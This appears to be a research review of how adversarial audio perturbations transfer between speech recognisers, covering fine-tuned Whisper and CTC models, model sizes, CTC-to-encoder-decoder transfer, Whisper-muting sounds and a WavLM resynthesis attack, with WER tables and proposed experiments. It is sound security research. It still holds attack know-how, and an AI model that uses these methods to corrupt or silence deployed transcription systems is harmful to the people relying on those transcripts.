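*Seeds Before Objectives* (2026) reports the same pattern in w2v-BERT 2.0, another self-supervised encoder, fine-tuned with the CTC loss for Garhwali, an Indian language with little transcribed speech. The researchers trained a single output layer to transcribe from one encoder layer at a time. Fine-tuning lowered the WER by 9 points at layer 4 and by 53 points at layer 24, the top layer. The result comes from one training run, and the researchers treat it as exploratory.

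In *Understanding Multilingual Medical ASR Adaptation Through Layer-Wise Analysis* (2026), Kahali, Bose and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper small on English medical phrases and compared its encoder with the original. They used a similarity score on which 1 means that the vectors have the same geometry. The score stayed between 0.946 and 1.000 in all 12 layers, and the largest changes were in layers 8 to 12. *Probing Whisper for Dysarthric Speech in Detection and Assessment* (2025) attributes the stability of Whisper's lower layers to weak gradients, which hardly change the weights there.

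None of these four studies involved adversarial noise, so the link to transfer is an inference. If a perturbation causes its damage in the lower layers, the private model's lower layers will distort the recording almost as the public model's do. The retrained upper layers will then receive vectors unlike those they were trained on. This would also explain how an attack on the encoder alone could ruin the transcripts of recognisers whose output layers the attacker had no access to.

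However, nobody has traced where in the network these perturbations act. The Whisper scores could also simply mean that the whole encoder changed very little, leaving the two models nearly the same in every layer. Layers that agree on clean speech could still react differently to adversarial noise. To separate these possibilities, someone could fine-tune several copies of one model, freezing different layers in each, and compare how well the same perturbations transfer.

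A perturbation computed on an image model does not always work on fine-tuned versions of that model. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) computed perturbations on three public image models and tested them on versions fine-tuned to classify photographs. Versions fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, classified only 5 to 16% of the attacked images correctly. When all the weights were trained, accuracy under the same attacks was 76 to 92%, so the attacks lost most of their effect.

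How far the weights move during fine-tuning may explain the difference between the image models and the twelve recognisers better than whether the task changed. The image models had to learn a new task and the recognisers did not, but this cannot fully explain the difference, because the wav2vec 2.0 encoder also had to learn a new task and its descendants stayed vulnerable. Nafez and colleagues used a small learning rate (0.00001) for the twelve recognisers, which may have kept them close to the public models, but they did not measure the distance.

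## Does model size change how well perturbations transfer?

Whisper comes in five original sizes, and most CTC families come in two or three, so an attacker may know which family a company uses without knowing which size. The damage then depends on how hard the target model is to fool, even with access to its weights, and on how much of a perturbation's effect carries over from one size to another. These two factors are easy to confuse, since a perturbation made on a small model may do little to a large one simply because the large one is hard to fool.

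### White-box attacks on Whisper

Olivier and Raj attacked the five multilingual Whisper models and the English-only versions of the four smaller sizes. They ran untargeted PGD on 75 LibriSpeech recordings at 35 dB, and a targeted attack on 17 recordings, using the same target sentence for each. A targeted attack counted as a success only if Whisper's transcript matched the target sentence exactly. The bracketed figures in the table are the average SNR of the successful noise.

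| Size | Untargeted WER, multilingual | Untargeted WER, English-only | Targeted successes out of 17, multilingual | Targeted successes out of 17, English-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 103% | 99.0% | 14 (36.6 dB) | 16 (41.3 dB) |
| base | 90.3% | 92.8% | 13 (35.1 dB) | 17 (38.7 dB) |
| small | 75.4% | 67.2% | 9 (32.0 dB) | 14 (40.0 dB) |
| medium | 49.5% | 52.9% | 11 (29.5 dB) | 13 (40.5 dB) |
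| large | 45.3% | no such model | 14 (26.6 dB) | no such model |

WER under untargeted attack falls at every step from tiny to large. The large model is the most resistant, but its WER of 45% still makes a transcript useless for most purposes.

Targeted success does not fall steadily as model size increases. The attack succeeded as often on the large multilingual model as on the tiny one, and with only 17 recordings the dip in the middle could easily be chance. But the attack needed much louder noise on the larger multilingual models. The SNR drops by 10 dB from tiny to large, which means ten times the noise energy. The settings do not explain this, because the attack penalised loud noise more heavily on the three larger sizes than on the two smaller ones. Olivier and Raj also state that they count only successes above 30 dB, but this cannot be right for the medium and large models, because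 their average SNRs are below that. Under a strict 30 dB limit, the large model would probably have looked more robust. The English-only models show no such trend in SNR.

### Newer measurements

These figures date from 2022. In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) ran untargeted PGD on many recognisers, including the later Whisper large-v2. They reported how many points each model's WER rose above its clean value, averaged over four noise levels between 40 and 10 dB.

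| Whisper model | Rise on LibriSpeech | Rise on TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| tiny | not reported | 110.9 |
| base | 96.7 | 80.3 |
| small | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| medium | 51.9 | 61.3 |
| large-v2 | 43.6 | 63.6 |

On audiobooks the pattern from 2022 holds. On TED talks the benefit of size stops at medium.

The effect of size is less consistent in other model families. On LibriSpeech, the attack raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 Base by 53.6 points and that of Large by 44.3. With HuBERT, the larger model did worse, as WER rose by 54.4 points for XLarge and 50.0 for Large. Shah and colleagues fitted a line through the results for all their models and concluded that larger ones tend to be more robust, but size predicts robustness poorly across families. The WER of Canary, a billion-parameter encoder-decoder model from Nvidia, rose by 61.7 points on the same recordings, well above the increase for the much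 smaller wav2vec 2.0 Large.

Nafez and colleagues (2026) report the most recent white-box figures, from attacks on public base models. Averaged over Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, WER reached 143% on Whisper-medium and 148% on Whisper-large-v3-turbo, so the newer model was no harder to fool. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because turbo has a much smaller decoder than the full large model and only slightly more parameters than medium.

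### Between sizes of the same CTC model

The best evidence on transfer itself comes from Olivier and colleagues (2022), who computed targeted perturbations on each model in turn, with 1,000 optimisation steps, and tried them on all the others. The scores count matching characters, so chance level is about 15 to 20%. As before, each column is a source model, except the last, which shows how well the attack did when they computed it on the target model itself.

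| Source and target | Success on the target | Target's own white-box score |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Large → XLarge | 83.9% | 87.7% |
| HuBERT XLarge → Large | 56.8% | 97.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base → Large | 44.6% | 67.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large → Base | 47.1% | 96.4% |
| Data2Vec Base → Large | 25.0% | 94.5% |
| Data2Vec Large → Base | 24.2% | 98.4% |

Perturbations made on HuBERT Large worked almost as well on XLarge as those made on XLarge itself, so an attacker would have gained hardly anything from having the bigger model's weights. Perturbations made on XLarge lost more than a third of the possible score when used on Large.

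For wav2vec 2.0, the raw transfer scores are about equal in both directions, but transfer from Base to Large is stronger relative to the white-box scores. Perturbations from Base were about two-thirds as effective on Large as a white-box attack, while those from Large were only half as effective on Base.

Perturbations barely transferred between the two Data2Vec models because these models are poor sources, at least for this attack, not because they are robust targets. Perturbations from HuBERT Large scored 69.0% on Data2Vec Large, almost three times as much as those from the smaller Data2Vec model.

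The grid also shows whether a large model makes a better source in general, if we look only at targets from the other two families:

- HuBERT XLarge was a worse source than HuBERT Large for all five such targets, with scores of 42 to 51% against 56 to 72%.
- wav2vec 2.0 Base and Large were about equally good, averaging 29% and 31%.
- Data2Vec Large was better than Data2Vec Base for all five, but many of those scores are close to chance.

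A larger source model helped transfer in one family, hurt it in another and made no difference in the third. HuBERT XLarge's weakness as a source may be partly due to the attack. The attack ran for 1,000 steps on every model but reached a white-box score of only 87.7% on XLarge, so those perturbations may not have been fully optimized.

The size of the target model also made little difference. In the main experiment, which used two source models jointly, word-level success was 55.7% on wav2vec 2.0 Base and 50.7% on a wav2vec 2.0 Large model trained on the same data.

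The results above come from attacks on complete recognisers. When Olivier and Raj attacked the pretrained Base encoder alone, the attack had only a small effect on wav2vec 2.0 Large. Whether a perturbation transfers between model sizes may therefore depend on the attack's objective.

### From Whisper-small to tiny and large

There is much less evidence within the Whisper family. Liao and colleagues used Whisper-small to compute their resynthesised speech, which raised that model's WER from 4.75% to 75.43%, and then tested the same recordings on Whisper-tiny and Whisper-large. On the undefended large model, WER was 52.96%. If that model's WER on clean LibriSpeech recordings is about 4%, as Shah and colleagues found for large-v2, the increase was roughly 70% of the increase on Whisper-small.

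The missing 30% could mean that the attack weakened in transfer, or that the large model is harder to fool. We would need to compute the same attack on Whisper-large to tell which, but Liao and colleagues did not do this.

The reported Whisper-tiny figures are for defended versions. WER was 64.90% on a tiny model that had gone through adversarial training (training on attacked recordings) and 54.75% on one protected by WaveGuard, which transforms the sound before recognition. Both are higher than the WER for the undefended large model, so the attack, which was generated using neither model, caused more errors on the smaller one. This fits the white-box results.

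With ordinary added noise, PGD gave a WER of 61.06% on Whisper-small itself, and two stronger variants that use momentum gave 77.65% and 78.84%. Liao and colleagues show the results on tiny and large only in a chart, and describe them as moderate on undefended models and much weaker on defended ones. Their own attack, which resynthesises speech, beat the strongest competitor by an average of 26.6 points across all their target models. Ordinary noise therefore seems to transfer less well than resynthesised speech, but because the targets include CTC models, the average does not isolate the effect of model size.

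### A sound that silences one size at a time

The clearest negative result comes from *Muting Whisper*, in which Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for a universal perturbation that makes Whisper transcribe nothing. The perturbation is a 0.64-second sound played before the speech. They adjusted it by gradient descent over many LibriSpeech recordings so that Whisper's first token would be the marker that ends the transcript.

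The experiment used a separate adversarial sound for each of eight models, ranging from tiny to medium, in multilingual and English-only versions. Each sound silenced the model it was made for on 97.8 to 99.7% of new recordings. A random sound of the same length had no effect.

None of the adversarial sounds that Raina and colleagues tested on a different size of Whisper model worked. The sound made for multilingual Whisper-tiny silenced base, small and medium on 0.0% of the recordings, and the one made for medium also silenced the three smaller models on 0.0%. The transcripts kept their normal length of 17 to 18 words. The researchers did not report word error rate (WER) for these tests, so the sounds could still have changed some words.

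They then tried to learn one sound for several English-only models at once, with three random starting points for each combination, and kept the best:

| Models used in training | Models silenced |
|---|---|
| tiny, base | tiny |
| tiny, base, small | tiny, base |
| tiny, base, small, medium | tiny, medium |

The sound never silenced more than two models. Even the successes are not strictly transfer, because the optimisation had access to every model in the combination. In the second row, adding a third model unexpectedly made the attack succeed on base, where it had failed with two models. Some of the failures therefore probably happened because the optimisation got stuck, and a sound that works on more model sizes may exist.

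A different explanation, from Raina and colleagues, is that every recogniser must learn the real sound of a word such as "zoo", but the end marker has no real sound, so each model learns its own arbitrary sound for it. This fits Olivier and colleagues' test with the word "But", which has a real sound and transferred 18% of the time.

To test the idea, Raina and colleagues measured the similarity between the vector each Whisper model stores for its end marker and the vectors it stores for ordinary text tokens. They then measured how much this pattern of similarities changes from one model to another. They expected that a shared sound could exist if the end marker's pattern changed by no more than the average for ordinary tokens plus two standard deviations.

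Their numbers support the explanation less well than they suggest. The end marker's pattern changed by 6.54 between multilingual tiny and base, above the limit of 1.94, and by 4.57 between tiny and small, below the limit of 7.90. The change stayed below the limit for four of the five multilingual pairs on which they tested transfer, yet transfer was zero for all five. A shared sound could still exist for those four pairs, since an attack on a single model would not necessarily find it. But the English-only tiny and base models exceed the limit by a wide margin, as do tiny and medium, and one sound still silenced both models in each of these pairs.

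Larger models were also harder to silence. The attack needed 40 passes over the training recordings for tiny and base, 120 for small and 160 for medium. When Raina and colleagues shortened the sound, it lost its effect sooner on the larger models and on the multilingual ones. This casts some doubt on the 2022 white-box comparison, which gave every size the same 200 steps of PGD. If large models need more steps, part of their apparent robustness may come from stopping the attack too early.

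Shah and colleagues tested another kind of universal perturbation, a fixed noise added on top of the speech, and reported that smaller Whisper models resist it better. This holds on TED talks, where WER rose by between 1.3 points for tiny and 9.0 for large-v2, but on LibriSpeech tiny was the most vulnerable, with a rise of 22.5 points compared with 3.4 for large-v2. They learned each noise on the same model they attacked, so these figures measure transfer between recordings, not between model sizes.

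### Size or training data?

Large models often have more training data than small ones, so an apparent effect of size may come from the data. Whisper is a good test case because its original multilingual models were all trained on the same 680,000 hours of audio. The fall in untargeted WER from 103% to 45.3% must therefore come from model size or from the fixed number of attack steps.

A comparison with another recogniser supports this. Olivier and Raj also attacked an encoder-decoder Transformer with 165 million parameters, trained only on LibriSpeech. At 35 dB its WER was 75.9%, almost the same as the 75.4% for Whisper-small, which is broadly similar in size but was trained on about 700 times as much speech. The extra data did help against random noise. With white noise as loud as the speech, WER was 89.1% for the LibriSpeech model and 52.0% for Whisper-small.

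In CTC models, pretraining data can matter more than size. The 2022 grid contains two wav2vec 2.0 Large models, one pretrained on 960 hours of audiobooks and the other on 60,000. Targeted attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time from the first to the second and 37.3% in the other direction. Between Base and Large models with the same pretraining data, the rate was about 45% both ways, so changing the recordings reduced transfer more than changing the number of layers from 12 to 24. White-box vulnerability followed a similar pattern in Shah and colleagues' tests on LibriSpeech, where the increase was 58.0 points for a Large model pretrained on 60,000 hours and 44.3 for one pretrained on 960, a bigger gap than the one between Base and Large. The 60,000-hour model also had an extra round of training on model-generated transcripts, so the amount of speech may not be the only cause.

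Multilingual training makes it harder to isolate the effect of size on targeted attacks against Whisper. Over the four sizes that exist in both versions, the attack succeeded 47 times out of 68 on the multilingual models and 60 times on the English-only ones. The multilingual models also required noise that was 4 to 11 dB louder. For untargeted attacks, neither version was consistently more robust. Olivier and Raj suggest that learning many languages helps against targeted attacks, but the difference may just come from the extra data, since the multilingual models were trained on 243,000 more hours of speech. Because the large model exists only as a multilingual one, we cannot check whether size alone would have made it need such loud noise.

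Larger Whisper models are harder to fool with untargeted attacks, up to a point. I found no comparable rule for transfer. In the CTC families, how well perturbations transfer depends on the family and the direction, and a difference in size does not by itself protect a model.

For Whisper, nobody seems to have computed ordinary PGD noise on each of the five sizes and tested it on all five. Liao and colleagues cover one source and two other sizes, and Nafez and colleagues tested transfer only from each public model to its own fine-tuned versions. Many attack papers test only the smaller models. For example, *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, a 2025 paper on suppressing parts of a transcript, covers two of the smallest sizes and leaves the larger ones, which it describes as more robust, to future work. A useful grid of source and target models would keep the recordings and SNR the same and run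 each attack until the source model's WER stops rising. The white-box results on the diagonal would then show how much of each failure to transfer is due to the target's own robustness. Separate grids for the English-only and multilingual models would show whether the languages matter too.

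## Do perturbations made on CTC models work on encoder-decoder models?

Perturbations computed on CTC models have ruined the transcripts of several encoder-decoder models but had almost no effect on Whisper-small, which seems to be the only Whisper model tested this way in published work. No encoder-decoder model output a target sentence in any of these tests. The tests on Whisper used a very different attack from the successful ones, so they do not show that Whisper is immune.

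### A different decoder on the same encoder

Olivier and Raj ran the first of these tests in 2022 on two encoder-decoder models from the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain, one with Transformer layers and the other with recurrent layers. Both were trained on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech and used the same vocabulary of 5,000 subwords. The CTC models in the test were the encoders of these two models, used without their decoders.

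The researchers used two attacks to compute perturbations on a CTC recogniser, then ran the perturbed recordings through an encoder-decoder model. The untargeted attack was PGD with 100 steps at 25 dB, and the targeted attack was Carlini-Wagner with 5,000 steps on 100 recordings.

| Source → target | Target's clean WER | WER after PGD | WER against the target sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| recurrent CTC → recurrent encoder-decoder (same encoder) | 5.0% | 121% | 85.8% |
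| recurrent CTC → Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 34.3% | 108% |
| Transformer CTC → recurrent encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 14.1% | 95.8% |

In the first pair, the attack never used the decoder, but the decoder received the same distorted vectors as the CTC output layer and failed just as badly. Its WER of 121% means it inserted at least 21 words for every 100 spoken. This perturbation therefore still worked when the only change was how the model turned vectors into text.

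The models in the other two pairs share training data but no weights. The study has no random-noise control, but the noise from Olivier and Raj's separate attack on a wav2vec 2.0 encoder can roughly stand in for one. That noise gave the recurrent encoder-decoder model a WER of 6.9% at 30 dB and 23.5% at 20 dB, so we would expect something like 13 to 15% at 25 dB. The 14.1% in the last row is therefore no higher than we would expect from noise made for an unrelated model. On the Transformer encoder-decoder model, we would expect about 6% by the same reasoning, but the measured WER was 34.3%. That pair shows transfer from a CTC model to an encoder-decoder model with different weights and a different type of layer.

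This case still favours the attacker, because both models were trained on the same recordings and the target's encoder was trained partly with a CTC loss. Olivier and Raj did not report results for the Transformer encoder-decoder model paired with its own detached encoder, which would have shown whether the 121% is typical of shared encoders.

The targeted attack failed in all three pairs, but two of the failures are weak evidence about transfer. The Carlini-Wagner attack keeps lowering its limit on the noise, so its perturbations end up about as quiet as the source model allows. In the white-box tests, the average SNR was 40 dB on the Transformer CTC model and 23 dB on the recurrent one. The recurrent encoder-decoder model was much harder to attack. Even a direct attack on it needed noise at 14 dB and produced the target sentence on only 66% of the recordings. Noise at 40 dB has about 1/400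 of that energy, and noise at 23 dB about an eighth, so neither was likely to work on this model.

The middle row is more informative because the perturbations were loud enough but pushed the encoder-decoder model in the wrong direction. A direct attack on this Transformer model succeeded every time at 37 dB. Perturbations made on the recurrent CTC model had about 25 times as much energy, but the output had almost nothing in common with the target sentence.

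### Noise from two self-supervised models

Later in 2022, Olivier and colleagues tried a stronger attack on three encoder-decoder models. They reused 85 recordings, each three to seven seconds long, that had been perturbed using wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large. These recordings had made other self-supervised CTC models output whole target sentences.

Two of the three targets came from SpeechBrain. The third was Speech2Text, a Transformer encoder-decoder model from the fairseq toolkit. All three were trained on LibriSpeech transcripts without self-supervised pretraining. The table also includes M-CTC-Large, a multilingual CTC model that was also trained without self-supervised pretraining. Success rates are measured by word, and each aim has one column for results at 30 dB and one for results at 22 dB.

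| Target model | Clean WER | Targeted, 30 dB | Targeted, 22 dB | Untargeted, 30 dB | Untargeted, 22 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech2Text | 3.5% | 7.3% | 2.3% | 63.3% | 74.6% |
| SpeechBrain, recurrent | 2.9% | 5.9% | 1.5% | 86.4% | 76.8% |
| SpeechBrain, Transformer | 2.3% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| M-CTC-Large | 21.7% | 7.5% | 3.5% | 76.4% | 83.4% |

These models did not transcribe the target sentences. Their targeted success of 6 or 7% probably reflects common words such as "the" that happen to fall in the right place. If the attack had been pushing their output toward the targets, louder noise should have raised the score, as it did on most of the self-supervised models. Instead, with about six times the noise energy, targeted success fell to between 1 and 2%.

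Encoder-decoder models resisted targeted attacks from CTC models, but the study doesn't establish that their architecture was the reason. M-CTC-Large and the wav2vec 2.0 models that the same researchers trained from scratch resisted the attacks equally well. Like the encoder-decoder models, they had no self-supervised pretraining, and the study includes no encoder-decoder model that had it.

The untargeted results are much more worrying for anyone who runs an encoder-decoder model. The attack was designed to produce a chosen sentence, and although it failed to do that, it still garbled the transcript.

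Ordinary sensitivity to noise cannot explain the damage. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR*, added white noise at 30 dB to 500 LibriSpeech recordings, and three sizes of Speech2Text each stayed within 0.1 points of their clean WER. For the SpeechBrain Transformer, the wav2vec 2.0 encoder attack is again a rough control, since at 30 dB it left a model of the same kind at its clean WER.

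The exact percentages are less reliable. Oddly, two of the models apparently did better when the noise was louder. A few very long transcripts could explain this if the researchers applied the cap on untargeted success to the WER of the whole set rather than to that of each recording. They seem to have done so, because the paper gives 100% for wav2vec 2.0 Base, while Olivier's description of the published recordings lists a WER of 108%. If so, even the 100% scores on the CTC models need not mean that every transcript was ruined.

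At normal reading speed, 85 recordings of about five seconds contain about 1,100 words, so one transcript that loops for 100 extra words would add about nine points to the word error rate. That could change the order of the three encoder-decoder models, so their ranking means little. Extra words alone could explain a rise of 60 to 88 points only if the decoders had invented between 650 and 1,000 of them. We would need insertion counts to rule that out completely, but it seems more likely that most transcripts were badly wrong.

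### Four attacks on Whisper-small

The 2026 study by Xie and colleagues is the one that tested perturbations on Whisper. Their generator uses a language model's prediction of the next words to make three seconds of noise at 20 dB. They trained it on a CTC model, then ran the perturbed LibriSpeech recordings through Whisper-small without changing anything else.

The perturbations had almost no effect on Whisper-small. To find out why, the researchers repeated the test with three variations on the attack, each in the same twelve combinations of prefix length and delay. The table gives averages over the twelve combinations, and the averages for the source models come from the study's full results. WER on clean audio is about 2% for the CTC models and 4% for Whisper-small.

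| Attack | WER on the source model | WER on the other CTC model | WER on Whisper-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| generator trained on wav2vec 2.0 | 21.4% | 11.3% | 4.37% |
| generator trained on HuBERT | 19.2% | 8.4% | 4.39% |
| generator trained on wav2vec 2.0, given the real words | 17.4% | not reported | 4.47% |
| universal perturbation made on wav2vec 2.0 | 13.3% | 8.5% | 4.58% |

The highest WER among the 48 results on Whisper-small was 5.31%. Within the three seconds of noise, the median WER was 0% in all 48 settings, so at least half the recordings had no word errors there. In every setting, fewer than 9% of recordings got worse by 10 points or more on Whisper-small, while on HuBERT that share reached 51%. After subtracting the clean error rates, the generator trained on wav2vec 2.0 kept about 48% of its effect on HuBERT and less than 2% on Whisper-small.

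Even the small rise of 0.3 to 0.5 points may not come from transfer. Xie and colleagues report no random-noise control on Whisper, and Zhang and colleagues found that random noise at about 15 dB added half a point to HuBERT's WER. The attacks that were strongest on their source models also had the least effect on Whisper-small, although the differences are too small to mean much.

Each variation rules out one possible explanation for the failure. One is that the language model predicted the coming words badly, so the noise was built for a sentence nobody spoke. In the third row, the generator received the source model's own transcript of the words in the noisy stretch, and the attack still failed. Better predictions would therefore not have made it succeed. Using the transcript did not make the attack stronger in general, since the generator that received it did worse on its own source model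 than the one that used predictions.

The universal perturbation, which uses no generator and does not adapt to the recording, transferred to HuBERT but did no better on Whisper-small than the generator's perturbations. This is evidence against the explanation that the generator learned tricks that work on only one network. Training on HuBERT instead of wav2vec 2.0 did not help either, which suggests that the problem is not a peculiarity of wav2vec 2.0. This last comparison is the weakest, because HuBERT has nearly the same architecture and was trained on the same audiobooks, so a less similar CTC model might still be a better source.

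Xie and colleagues conclude from these results that the gap is a property of the target's architecture and not of any attack design or choice of source, but their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that broad. The 48 results are not independent failures, because they all use the same target model, the same length and loudness of noise, and a self-supervised CTC source. Whisper-small also differs from the CTC models in much more than its decoder, including its input and its training data. Finding out whether the attack fails on encoder-decoder models in general or only on Whisper would require a second encoder-decoder model, preferably one trained on LibriSpeech. The results also don't show whether Whisper-tiny would have held up as well as Whisper-small, because only one size of Whisper was tested.

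The experiments also did not include a CTC target without self-supervised pretraining. If the generator had failed on one too, it would have worked only on models with such pretraining, and the decoder might be irrelevant.

Noise computed on CTC models gave opposite results on two encoder-decoder models. In 2022, untargeted attacks succeeded 91% of the time against the SpeechBrain Transformer, while in 2026 Whisper-small had a WER of 4.4 to 4.6%. Whisper can still be fooled by noise computed on Whisper itself, which dramatically degraded its transcripts at 35 to 45 dB in Olivier and Raj's study.

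### Why the results of 2022 and 2026 differ

The contrast is more puzzling because the 2026 noise, where it was present, had ten times as much energy relative to the speech as the 2022 noise. If only loudness mattered, Whisper-small should have been affected more.

The length of the noise explains part of the difference in overall WER. In 2022 the noise covered the whole of each recording, while in 2026 it covered only three seconds of recordings that were often much longer, so it missed most of the words. But this cannot explain why the median WER inside those three seconds was zero. A short burst might still be easier to resist than continuous noise, since a recogniser can use the clean speech before and after it. But HuBERT also had clean speech around the noise and still made many errors, so this context is of limited help, at least to CTC models.

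The 2022 attack used two source models, which favours noise that works on more than one network. Noise made on a single recurrent CTC model was enough to raise the SpeechBrain Transformer's WER to 34%, but that source was not self-supervised and had been trained on the same transcripts as the target. None of the 2022 tests used wav2vec 2.0 Large or HuBERT Large as the only source for an attack on an encoder-decoder model.

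The attacks also differ in their aims and in how they compute the noise. Olivier and colleagues adjusted each perturbation to its recording over 10,000 steps, while Xie and colleagues' generator produces each one in a single attempt. A targeted attack must change nearly every word to impose a new sentence, so even when it fails to impose that sentence on another model, it may cause more errors than an untargeted attack does. No study has compared the two kinds of attack on an encoder-decoder model.

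I think the way the noise is made matters a great deal. When Olivier and Raj attacked the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 Base encoder, they also adjusted the noise to each recording, for 500 steps, and covered the whole recording. At 20 dB, this raised the WER of the Transformer encoder-decoder model only from 4.1% to 8.4%. That model was trained on LibriSpeech and is of the same type as the one on which the two-source attack scored 91%, so covering the whole recording and adjusting the noise to it were not enough for a strong attack. The two-source attack also used complete recognisers, larger models, far more steps and a target sentence, and some combination of these made it much more damaging.

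So a weak attack from a self-supervised CTC model can leave a LibriSpeech-trained encoder-decoder model nearly as unaffected as Whisper-small was. This makes the 2026 result less surprising, but it does not show that a stronger attack would have worked on Whisper.

The choice of target model probably matters too. Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence, although their source models were encoder-decoder rather than CTC models. They computed noise at 30 dB on one size of Speech2Text, with 50 steps per recording, and tested it on another size and on the two smallest Whisper models. They tried both ordinary PGD and a version that uses a speech detector to discard gradients outside the spoken parts.

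| Noise on LibriSpeech recordings | Speech2Text-medium | Whisper-tiny | Whisper-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.3% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| white noise | 3.3% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| PGD on Speech2Text-small | 26.7% | 12.6% | 8.8% |
| speech-only attack on Speech2Text-small | 49.3% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| PGD on Speech2Text-large | 46.7% | 18.1% | 14.2% |
| speech-only attack on Speech2Text-large | 62.4% | 36.1% | 29.7% |

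In every row with adversarial noise, the Whisper models' WER rose by only a fifth to a half as much as Speech2Text-medium's. A model of the same type as the source can therefore be a difficult target, and not every failure on Whisper comes from the difference between CTC and encoder-decoder models. It is unclear how much of this gap is due to Whisper's training data, since the Speech2Text models also share a design, which could explain some of it.

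The same table shows that perturbations made on CTC models can work on Whisper. The best attack raised Whisper-base's error rate from 4.5% to 29.7% with noise ten decibels quieter than Xie and colleagues used, and the choice of attack alone doubled the effect. The effect was smaller on a second dataset, LJSpeech, where the same attack raised Whisper-base's error rate from 3.8% to 16.9%. Whisper-base was also consistently harder to attack than Whisper-tiny, so Whisper-small might well be harder still.

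From these results, I expect both causes contributed. The 2026 attack was a poor test of what CTC-based noise can do to an encoder-decoder model, and Whisper is a harder target than the models tested in 2022. How much each cause contributed is unknown.

### The comparison that would decide it

Both studies changed the attack and the target model together, so only two of the four combinations have results. The upper figures are untargeted success rates and the lower ones are WERs.

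| Attack from CTC models | Encoder-decoder models trained on LibriSpeech | Whisper-small |
|---|---|---|
| noise adjusted to each recording, two sources (2022) | 63–91% | no published result |
| generator or universal noise, one source (2026) | no published result | 4.4–4.6% |

The upper right cell would take very little work to fill. Olivier's *librispeech_asr_adversarial* makes the 2022 recordings publicly available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with about seven minutes of speech at each noise level. It also includes the clean originals and a version with simulated room echo, and each recording comes with its true transcript and its target sentence. The dataset's description gives results only for a wav2vec 2.0 model, and nobody seems to have published a test of the recordings on Whisper.

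If these recordings gave Whisper-small a WER of 60% or more, the failure in 2026 would be due to the attack. A WER near 4% would mean that Whisper resists noise that makes other encoder-decoder models fail, and something particular to Whisper would have to explain why. Given Gao and colleagues' results, a WER between these two values seems most likely.

To fill the lower left cell, Xie and colleagues would need to run their generator's recordings through Speech2Text or a SpeechBrain model. Their stated next step is instead to train the generator on CTC models and Whisper together. That would test whether one noise can fool both kinds of recogniser, but because Whisper would then be a source model, success would not be evidence of transfer from CTC models alone.

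No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made the deciding comparison, though one came close. Nafez and colleagues computed PGD noise on two CTC models and two Whisper models, over whole recordings and in the same three languages. They tested it only on fine-tuned versions of the model it came from. Running the noise from MMS-1B through Whisper-medium would give a direct test from CTC to Whisper, on about four hours of speech per language and with a strong attack. (Liao and colleagues cover only the opposite direction.)

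Xie and colleagues also made PGD perturbations on wav2vec 2.0 as a baseline but did not test them on Whisper. These perturbations may be too weak for such a test to be informative. With a one-second prefix and no delay, PGD reached a WER of 17.0% on wav2vec 2.0 itself, while the generator reached 35.6%. PGD should do at least as well as the generator because only PGD can adjust its noise to the full recording and the correct transcript, so the researchers probably stopped it well short of its limit.

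Any of these tests should include the usual controls: random noise at the same SNR, a separate count of insertions, and a direct attack on Whisper with noise of the same length and loudness. They should also include a CTC target without self-supervised pretraining, such as the wav2vec 2.0 models that Olivier and colleagues trained from scratch. If noise from pretrained CTC models damaged these models less than it damaged Speech2Text, the difference between CTC and encoder-decoder models would not explain where transfer fails.

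## Do perturbations made on Whisper work on CTC models?

In 2026, Liao and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial noise computed on Whisper-small mostly failed on CTC models, but an attack that resynthesises the speech made two of them get about 40% of the words wrong. They interpret this as a weakness that Whisper and CTC models share. However, the resynthesis attack also relies on WavLM, a speech encoder closely related to the CTC models they tested, so its success on those models may have little to do with Whisper.

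### Changing the features instead of the waveform

Instead of adding noise to the waveform, Liao and colleagues compute

$$x_{\text{adv}}=V(E(x)+\delta)$$

Here E is the WavLM encoder, which turns the recording x into a series of feature vectors. The perturbation δ is a small change to these features, and the vocoder V turns the changed features back into a waveform. The attack adjusts only δ, leaving E and V fixed, to make the correct transcript less probable for Whisper-small. Two penalties keep the speech natural by discouraging extra high-frequency energy and abrupt changes in the features from frame to frame.

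An attacker who adds noise to a waveform can change one sample and leave its neighbours alone. Changing one feature vector alters a whole stretch of sound, and the vocoder, which learned from real speech, tends to produce something speech-like. The range of sounds the vocoder can make restricts the attack, not the number of values the attacker can adjust. *Voice Conversion With Just Nearest Neighbors* (Baas, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2023) describes a voice converter that uses the same encoder, WavLM, which produces 1,024 numbers every 20 milliseconds, or 51,200 per second, compared with 16,000 samples per second in the waveform.

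The gradients run from Whisper back through the vocoder to δ and stop there, so the attack does not target WavLM itself. But WavLM's features determine what counts as a small change, because the attack limits the size of δ relative to them.

### About 40% of the words wrong

On 999 LibriSpeech recordings, the resynthesised speech gave a WER of 75.43% on Whisper-small, the source model, compared with 39.80% on HuBERT and 42.12% on wav2vec 2.0. The last two used CTC output and had no defences. If their clean WER was about 2%, as it usually is for their Large versions, a little over half of the effect transferred to them. About 70% transferred to Whisper-large, which belongs to the same model family as Whisper-small.

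Liao and colleagues show the CTC results for the waveform attacks only in a chart. They say most of these attacks transfer poorly, with WERs often close to the clean level.

Weakness on the source model does not explain why the waveform attacks failed. The two that use momentum reduced Whisper-small's accuracy slightly more than the resynthesised speech did, but they also degraded the sound more. NISQA, a program that predicts listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, gave the original recordings 3.71, the resynthesised speech 3.53 and the two momentum attacks about 2.5.

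The comparison is less fair to two of the other attacks. The sound that silences Whisper by imitating its end marker could hardly work on a CTC model, which has no end marker. Plain PGD ran at the loudest setting the researchers tried, an SNR of about 26 dB by Olivier and Raj's conversion from amplitude. Its quality scores were still well above the researchers' cut-off, so they could have allowed louder noise, which might have transferred better.

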